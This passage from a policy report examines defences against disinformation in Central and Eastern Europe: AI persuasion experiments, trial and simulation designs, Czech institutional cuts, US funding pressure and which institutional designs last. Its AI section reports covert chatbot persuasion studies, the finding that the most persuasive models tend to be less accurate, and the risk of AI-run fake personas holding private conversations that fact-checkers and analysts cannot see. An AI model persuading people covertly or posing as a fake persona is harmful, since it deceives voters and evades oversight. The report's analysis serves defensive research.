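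Turnout was the lowest in any Latvian parliamentary election, and one party had called for a boycott, claiming that a vote with less than 50% turnout would be illegitimate. Its website listed 43,692 supporters, but 12,219 of them were "non-citizens" (mostly Soviet-era settlers and their descendants), who cannot vote. The rest make up about 2% of the electorate, and some of them would probably not have voted even without the boycott call. Turnout has been falling since 1993, when it was 89.9%.

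### What AI persuasion experiments imply

Experiments can show whether a message changes minds, because researchers randomly choose who receives it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An operator who can get people into a conversation no longer needs a skilled human to hold it, and may not need a top model either. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cites earlier work by Hackenburg's group in which additional training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. That earlier work also found that the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

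*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people that was closer to a covert campaign. A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

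In Poland, about 185,000 voters, or 0.89% of those who chose a candidate in the second round, would have had to switch for Trzaskowski to win. On the numbers in the previous paragraph, and on the very generous assumption that a one-point shift in opinion moves one voter in a hundred, an operator using the covert method would have had to work on nearly nine voters in ten for eight weeks. With the open method, conversations with about one voter in 24, or some 880,000 in all, would have been enough.

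The second figure is too optimistic from the operator's point of view. People change their views on an economic policy more easily than their choice of president, and the effect of a single conversation may fade before polling day. Joshua Kalla, one of the three, and David Broockman had earlier reviewed 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that contact from campaigns has no persuasive effect on how people vote in general elections.

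However, "covert" means something different in an influence operation. The chatbot in the experiment hid that it was trying to persuade. A fake Polish pensioner on Facebook can argue openly for leaving the EU and hide only who runs the account. If a model can keep strangers talking to such a persona, the effect could be closer to 21 points than to 1. The recorded campaigns in the region have mainly used videos and posts, which neither experiment tested. The main risk is therefore that operators move from publishing content to holding conversations, probably in private messages, which fact-checkers and NASK's analysts do not see.

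### A testbed without a control group

Poland, Czechia and Latvia differ in too many ways for a comparison of their elections to isolate the effect of any defence. Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority, Poland has a long quarrel with Ukraine over wartime massacres, and Czechia has never had a land border with Russia. Nobody can observe how Latvia's election would have gone without VDD or the deepfake law. Comparing a country with itself over time is little better, since voters, platforms and the war change between elections. Cho and Yoon had this problem when they compared known Russian trolls from 2016 with the general public of 2024.

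Better detection can make the published record misleading. Suppose operators run 100 campaigns one year and analysts find 40. The next year operators run 150 and analysts, with better tools, find 90. The published count more than doubles, which looks like a sharp deterioration, although 60 campaigns went unnoticed in both years. An institution could also report fewer incidents only because its budget had shrunk.

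Most of the available verdicts come from organisations with an interest in them. VDD is responsible for preventing interference and also announces whether there was any, NASK judges the posts it reports, and companies such as Refute have a commercial reason to find threats. Their verdicts may still be right, and VDD's reluctance to blame Russia before finishing its checks is a good sign. But none of them publishes, before an election, what result would count as failure.

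### A study that could answer the question

A government could introduce one measure in stages and choose at random who gets it first. Poland, with 380 counties, would suit this well. The measure might be a short warning, by post and on local radio, about forged news reports and false claims about voting. A university would put the counties in random order and divide them into five groups of 76, which would receive the warning two weeks apart. At each stage, counties that had received it would be compared with counties still waiting. Any national news event would affect both, so it would not distort the comparison.

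The researchers would have to publish beforehand which outcomes they will measure. A sensible first outcome would be the share of people who believe a specific hoax circulating at the time. The questionnaire would also include some true stories and some that nobody ever published, to catch people who agree with everything or misremember. The researchers should also measure trust in genuine news, because a warning that makes people doubt everything would be a failure. A team with no stake in the programme should hold the data.

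The main difficulty is sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, each group needs roughly 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² people, where p is the share who believe the hoax. Detecting a two-point fall in belief from around 10% takes about 3,600 people per group, and more in practice because people in the same county resemble each other. Detecting a half-point change in an evenly divided vote takes about 160,000 per group. A study of beliefs is therefore affordable, but a study of votes would need official results by polling station and a good deal of luck.

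Flagging would be easier to test. When NASK's analysts have more posts waiting than they can report at once, they could report them in random order and record how many views each gains in the next two days. That would show how much reach an earlier report prevents. Urgent posts, such as false instructions on how to vote, should still go first and be left out of the experiment.

Simulations are a cheaper supplement. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds an artificial social network of up to 100,000 software agents. "Civilians" read and post, "operators" push a campaign through ten phases, and a hidden manager adjusts the operators' instructions. A post can have an effect only if a civilian encounters it. A language model then assesses the encounter, and a fixed rule determines how far the civilian's opinion moves. The same simulation is run again without the operators, and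 the difference between the two runs is the campaign's effect.

This gives the researchers the control group that Latvia lacks, but they choose the rule that turns exposure into opinion, so they cannot learn from the simulation how persuadable Latvians are. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. A planner could still enter the figures from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla into the simulation to estimate how large a campaign would have to be for a national poll to detect it.

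A simulation is most useful for testing detection. Its designers know which accounts belong to the operators, so they can calculate what share a monitoring tool misses, which nobody can do for a real election. Olejnik suggests unusual consistency as one sign of automation. He had four small models play eight political personas in 180 online debates, producing 11,520 replies, and found the personas remarkably consistent. Real people drift off the subject and contradict themselves, so an account that never does might be automated. However, one of the four models scored all the replies, without human raters, so the consistency needs checking against genuine Polish or Latvian accounts before anyone suspends a user for it.

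## What happens when governments or funders withdraw support?

Trials like these depend on institutions lasting long enough to finish them. Since 2025 the Czech government has closed one of the bodies that would have run such trials, and the United States has stopped paying for much of the independent work in the region.

### Czechia after the October 2025 election

Czech support was shrinking before Andrej Babiš returned to power. After Petr Fiala's government scrapped its disinformation commissioner in 2023, the national security adviser, Tomáš Pojar, took over part of the job, according to Rozanek's *Czech government removes media commissioner*. Fiala's government later appointed an army colonel, Otakar Foltýn, to coordinate strategic communication. Foltýn resigned, and the outgoing cabinet removed him from the post on 8 October 2025, four days after the election (Vláda České republiky,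 *Usnesení vlády České republiky ze dne 8. října 2025 č. 764*, 2025).

Babiš's coalition of ANO, SPD and the Motorists took office on 15 December and won a vote of confidence a month later, according to PISM's *Appointment of Andrej Babiš's Third Government in Czechia* (2026). The Czech government's draft programme, *Návrh programového prohlášení vlády České republiky* (2025), promised that the interior ministry would not restrict free speech or act as a "big brother". It also promised more capacity for the cyber security agency and greater resilience to hybrid threats. On paper, the coalition accepted that hostile states were a danger but objected to officials policing opinions.

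Honzejk (2026) writes in a newspaper commentary, *„Oni mně to neřekli!“ Západ buduje obranu proti dezinformacím*, that by the end of August 2026 the Czech government had ended strategic communication at the Government Office and in the ministries. The most obvious official motive is saving money. The government cut 322 posts across the state administration from January 2026, about 100 of them at the Government Office. The opposition MP Jan Lipavský says the motive was ideological.

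The department's budget partly supports the government's case. The department spent 47.4 million korunas in 2025, a little over $2 million, mainly on advertising space, radio spots and design, according to Úřad vlády's *Závěrečný účet za rok 2025*. Its largest campaign told people about public services, and smaller ones were about the liberation of 1945, the events of 1968 and the national flag. A government can drop most of that work without weakening the country's defences, but the department also watched for threats and coordinated the state's communication in a crisis.

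The state needed that work in August 2026. Besides the forged ambassador's profile and the copy of Czech Radio's website, the operators set up Facebook profiles that called for an anti-Polish demonstration. Týden reported that Babiš summoned the State Security Council on 27 August and complained that the intelligence services had told him late or not at all. Four days later, according to Blesk's *Babiš zuřil na vládě* (2026), he said that the foreign intelligence service had failed and that the real ambassador had also made mistakes. The cabinet adopted measures to handle future cases better.

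Lipavský blames the closed department for the late warning, which is plausible but unproven. An embassy can notice a fake profile of its ambassador without help from Prague, so Babiš may be right about that failure too. The department's absence probably mattered more afterwards, when several ministries had to agree on a single response. President Petr Pavel said the public had not fallen for the campaign, so the delay may have done little harm this time.

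### The hybrid-threat centre

The interior ministry's centre survived the cuts of 1 January 2026. The latest staffing figure that is easy to find is from August 2022, when the ministry counted ten posts, all filled, which was fewer than the founders had planned (Ministerstvo vnitra, 2022).

Other official work on hybrid threats has also continued. In February 2026 the State Security Council told the defence minister to submit an action plan for 2026–2027 to the cabinet (Bezpečnostní rada státu, *Usnesení Bezpečnostní rady státu ze dne 4. února 2026 č. 2*, 2026). In May the interior ministry invited bids for projects against hybrid threats under the EU's Internal Security Fund (Ministerstvo vnitra, *16. výzva OP FVB*, 2026). The defence ministry, however, said it had no specific plan for rebutting disinformation about its own work, although the draft programme had promised better strategic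 communication there (Ministerstvo obrany, 2026).

Staff departures from the interior ministry are a worse sign for the centre than the organisation chart. In July 2026 two officials were leaving: Radek Šubrt, the director of the security policy department, which housed the centre in 2022, and Jiří Pětioký, the senior analyst long responsible for the ministry's annual report on extremism. The report's new edition did not mention SPD, a governing party that had appeared in earlier editions. A court had fined the party three million korunas in June for inciting hatred. The news site Seznam Zprávy reported that the ministry's leadership had ordered political parties left out and that this contributed to both departures. The ministry denied it, and the minister called the reports false and manipulative, according to Týden's *„Lživé a manipulativní,“ reaguje Metnar na zprávy o vyřazení SPD* (2026).

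The post of national security adviser, which had inherited part of the disinformation work in 2023, was vacant in September 2026. Novinky's *Bezpečnost nemá kdo koordinovat, najděte si poradce, vyzývají Babiše experti* (2026) reported that experts were urging Babiš to fill it. According to Gruber's hostile commentary, *Jeho údiv je falešný. Babiš a jeho vláda národní pohromy klamat nepřestanou* (2026), Babiš has brought Natálie Vachatová of the Society for the Defence of Freedom of Expression, a critic of counter-disinformation work, into the Government Office. Rommen's *Czech government scraps licence fees for public media* (2026) reported that in June the cabinet approved a bill to replace public media licence fees with direct state funding, which critics call a threat to press freedom.

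### Poland and the Baltic states

Polish politicians disagree more about who may police speech than about Russia. President Karol Nawrocki, who vetoed the government's bill on platforms, is on a Russian wanted list over the removal of Soviet monuments. Transitions, a magazine covering Central and Eastern Europe, describes the general consensus in Poland as still anti-Russian.

That consensus does not protect particular institutions. The minister who supervises a Polish state research institute appoints its director, so whoever wins the 2027 parliamentary election can change the leadership of NASK. A new foreign minister could repeal the order that created the foreign ministry's disinformation centre. The previous government's commissioner for the security of the information space, Stanisław Żaryn, held the post only until power changed hands in December 2023.

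Governments in the Baltic states have changed often since 2014, but the main institutions have stayed open. A party that wanted to abolish the Lithuanian or Estonian arrangements would have to explain why Russia had become less dangerous. Politicians who agree about Russia can still disagree about particular security measures. In 2025, Estonian President Alar Karis twice refused to sign a law that would have made churches cut ties with foreign leaders who threatened national security, because he thought it restricted religious freedom too much.

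Lithuania has shown more serious strain. In autumn 2025 the governing coalition gave the culture ministry to Nemunas Dawn, a populist party. Its minister resigned after about a week, having avoided saying plainly whose territory Crimea was. That December thousands protested against a bill to make it easier to dismiss the head of LRT, the public broadcaster. In Latvia, the pro-Russian Sovereign Power list now has seats in parliament, but far too few to dismantle anything.

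### American money and its replacements

The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and then cancelled most of it. According to Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, Congress had set aside $268 million that year for independent media and the free flow of information worldwide. Transitions estimates that the EU's eleven Central and Eastern European members are losing up to $30–35 million a year. That would average about $3 million per country, more than the Czech strategic communication department spent in 2025. There seems to be no separate figure for fact-checkers in the five countries.

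Czech and Polish organisations have coped better than those in Hungary or Bulgaria, according to Marius Dragomir, who directs the Media and Journalism Research Center. He told Transitions that the Czech and Polish groups had turned to domestic donors, EU programmes and Nordic grants. Some of the domestic money comes in small sums. Deník Referendum, the Czech site that published Gruber's commentary, for example, has no paywall and asks readers for donations.

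EU funding is larger but time-limited. In 2025 the European Commission offered €5 million for a European network of fact-checkers, and it proposed €8.6 billion for culture, media and civil society across the EU in 2028–2034. Dragomir complains that much of the EU's spending in this field goes to short projects that map disinformation, when independent media need lasting support. Newsrooms that rely on a series of short grants may be unable to offer fact-checkers permanent contracts.

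Who distributes the money also matters. Governments draw up the national plans for part of the EU budget, and Gruber reports that the Czech plan for 2028–2034 has dropped support for civil society, media literacy and resilience to disinformation. Organisations can avoid this obstacle by applying directly to Brussels or through the EEA and Norway Grants, which reserve at least a tenth of their money for civil society funds that governments do not run.

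### Pressure from Washington

The United States has also put pressure on the people who do this work. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In May it announced visa restrictions for foreign officials it accused of censoring Americans. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, it barred five Europeans from entry: Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act (DSA); Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and the two heads of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse.

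HateAid is also a trusted flagger under the act. A Lithuanian or Latvian group applying for the same status would now have to consider whether its staff might lose access to the United States, where most of the platforms and many of the donors are. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, to which all five countries belong.

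The pressure has not stopped enforcement. The Commission opened its investigation into X's chatbot Grok a month after the visa bans. But the part of the X case that concerns information manipulation is still undecided after three years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay is due to difficult evidence or fear of American retaliation.

### Who decides what is disinformation?

Some of this pressure is self-interested, but the argument behind it deserves an answer. A government that pays officials to identify disinformation gives them power over its own critics. Even without improper orders, managers who owe their jobs to a minister may look harder at the opposition's exaggerations than at the minister's, and the public never sees the posts they chose to ignore. People who expect officials to report them may also keep lawful opinions to themselves, and nobody can measure how often this happens.

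In 2023 Poland's Law and Justice government created a commission on Russian influence that could bar people from posts involving public money for up to ten years. Opponents called the law "lex Tusk", after the opposition leader they thought it targeted. The president signed the law but soon had it amended to remove the penalties, and the new parliament dismissed the commission's members that November. The danger from Russia was real, but the law would have let the governing party's appointees decide which of its rivals had served Russia.

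NASK's handling of the Facebook adverts in May 2025 is harder to judge. NASK, which answers to a minister in the Trzaskowski camp, said the adverts might be a provocation meant to hurt Trzaskowski, whom they seemed to support. This explanation suited the government, but journalists traced the adverts to a Polish campaign group that sympathised with him. NASK was right to question anonymous advertisers and to publish its finding before the vote rather than withhold it, but it should not have speculated about the motive before it knew who had paid.

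The Czech extremism report points to the same weakness. If Seznam Zprávy's account is right, politicians used their control over the report to remove an ally from it. A state body that depends on ministers can stop accusing people it should accuse, whereas critics of counter-disinformation work usually fear that the state will accuse too many.

Supporters usually answer by pointing to independence, published criteria, judicial review and rules that let the state act only on behaviour. The Polish and Czech disputes are a good test of these answers.

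Independence from ministers would have helped in both cases. An electoral commission with its own analysts could have published the advert finding with less suspicion, if the parties trusted it. Published criteria are only a partial safeguard, because officials can apply good rules selectively. NASK could answer a charge of bias by publishing how many of the election posts it reported had helped or harmed each candidate, and by letting outside researchers check a random sample of those it decided not to report.

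Judicial review requires an official decision that a court can examine. Lithuania's regulator went to court before blocking unlicensed television sites, and courts can test whether such a restriction is proportionate. When a state institute flags a post, it only asks the platform to act, so the author of a deleted post has to challenge the platform and may never learn that the institute reported it. Platforms could reduce this problem by telling users when a public body has reported their post. In February 2022 the administrator of the .cz domain blocked eight websites at the Czech government's urging, without a law that provided for it.

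Limiting the state to judging behaviour is the strongest reply, since officials would no longer have to rule on opinions, but it would not necessarily keep them out of partisan disputes. In the case of the Polish adverts, NASK had looked at behaviour, namely hidden funding and unusual spending, and was still drawn into a partisan dispute because "foreign" and "provocation" are also political accusations. A narrower statement that named the accounts and the sums and asked Meta who had paid would have been easier to defend.

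In October 2026 the European Parliament was pressing for a tougher defence against foreign interference, while some members warned of censorship, according to Novinky's *Ruská hybridní válka v Evropě sílí* (2026).

### Which designs last?

The Czech strategic communication department was easy to close. Its director reported directly to the head of the Government Office, and its employees were outside the civil service, according to the Czech Government Office. The hybrid-threat centre is slightly more secure because it sits within a ministry, but it has no founding statute. The ministry set it up through an internal reorganisation, without a separate founding document, according to Ministerstvo vnitra's *Žádost o poskytnutí informací podle zákona č. 106/1999 Sb* (2018). Ministerstvo vnitra (2024) cites the general law on ministries and several government documents as the basis for its work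 on disinformation. Another reorganisation could end the centre without a vote in parliament.

| Design | Example | Who can end or weaken it | Main strength and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory body | BIS, LRTK | Parliament, or ministers through budgets and appointments | Hard to abolish; a loyal director can still change it |
| Ministry unit | Czech hybrid-threat centre | The minister | Close to decisions; depends on each government |
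| Military unit | Czech information and cyber forces | The defence minister | Steady funding; limited role in domestic debate |
| NGO | Demagog, Debunk.org | Donors and platforms | Free to criticise ministers; unstable income |
| University hub | BECID | The EU, when a grant ends | Trusted methods; short contracts |
| Volunteers | Propastop, the elves | The volunteers themselves | Cheap; no guaranteed hours |

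The Czech counter-intelligence service, BIS, has its own act of parliament, and its director, Michal Koudelka, was still warning publicly of Russian escalation in October 2026. A military command is also hard to abolish, but its commander can be removed. Sedlák's *Ministr obrany za podivných okolností odvolal velitele důležité kybernetické sekce armády* reports that the defence minister removed Radek Haratek, who had commanded the army's information and cyber forces since about mid-2023.

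A statute makes most sense for bodies that can block a site or impose a fine, because it gives the people they act against a legal basis for appeal. Judging whether a claim is true is better left to newsrooms and universities, which ministers cannot reorganise, though they need several funders so that no single one can close them. Volunteers are useful as a reserve. Propastop can keep watching Russian channels during a budget crisis, but its members have day jobs and cannot promise to respond at any hour.

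Non-governmental groups cannot do a government's job. The Czech fact-checkers at Demagog.cz kept publishing after the strategic communication department closed, but they have no authority to get the foreign ministry, the interior ministry and an embassy to agree on a statement.
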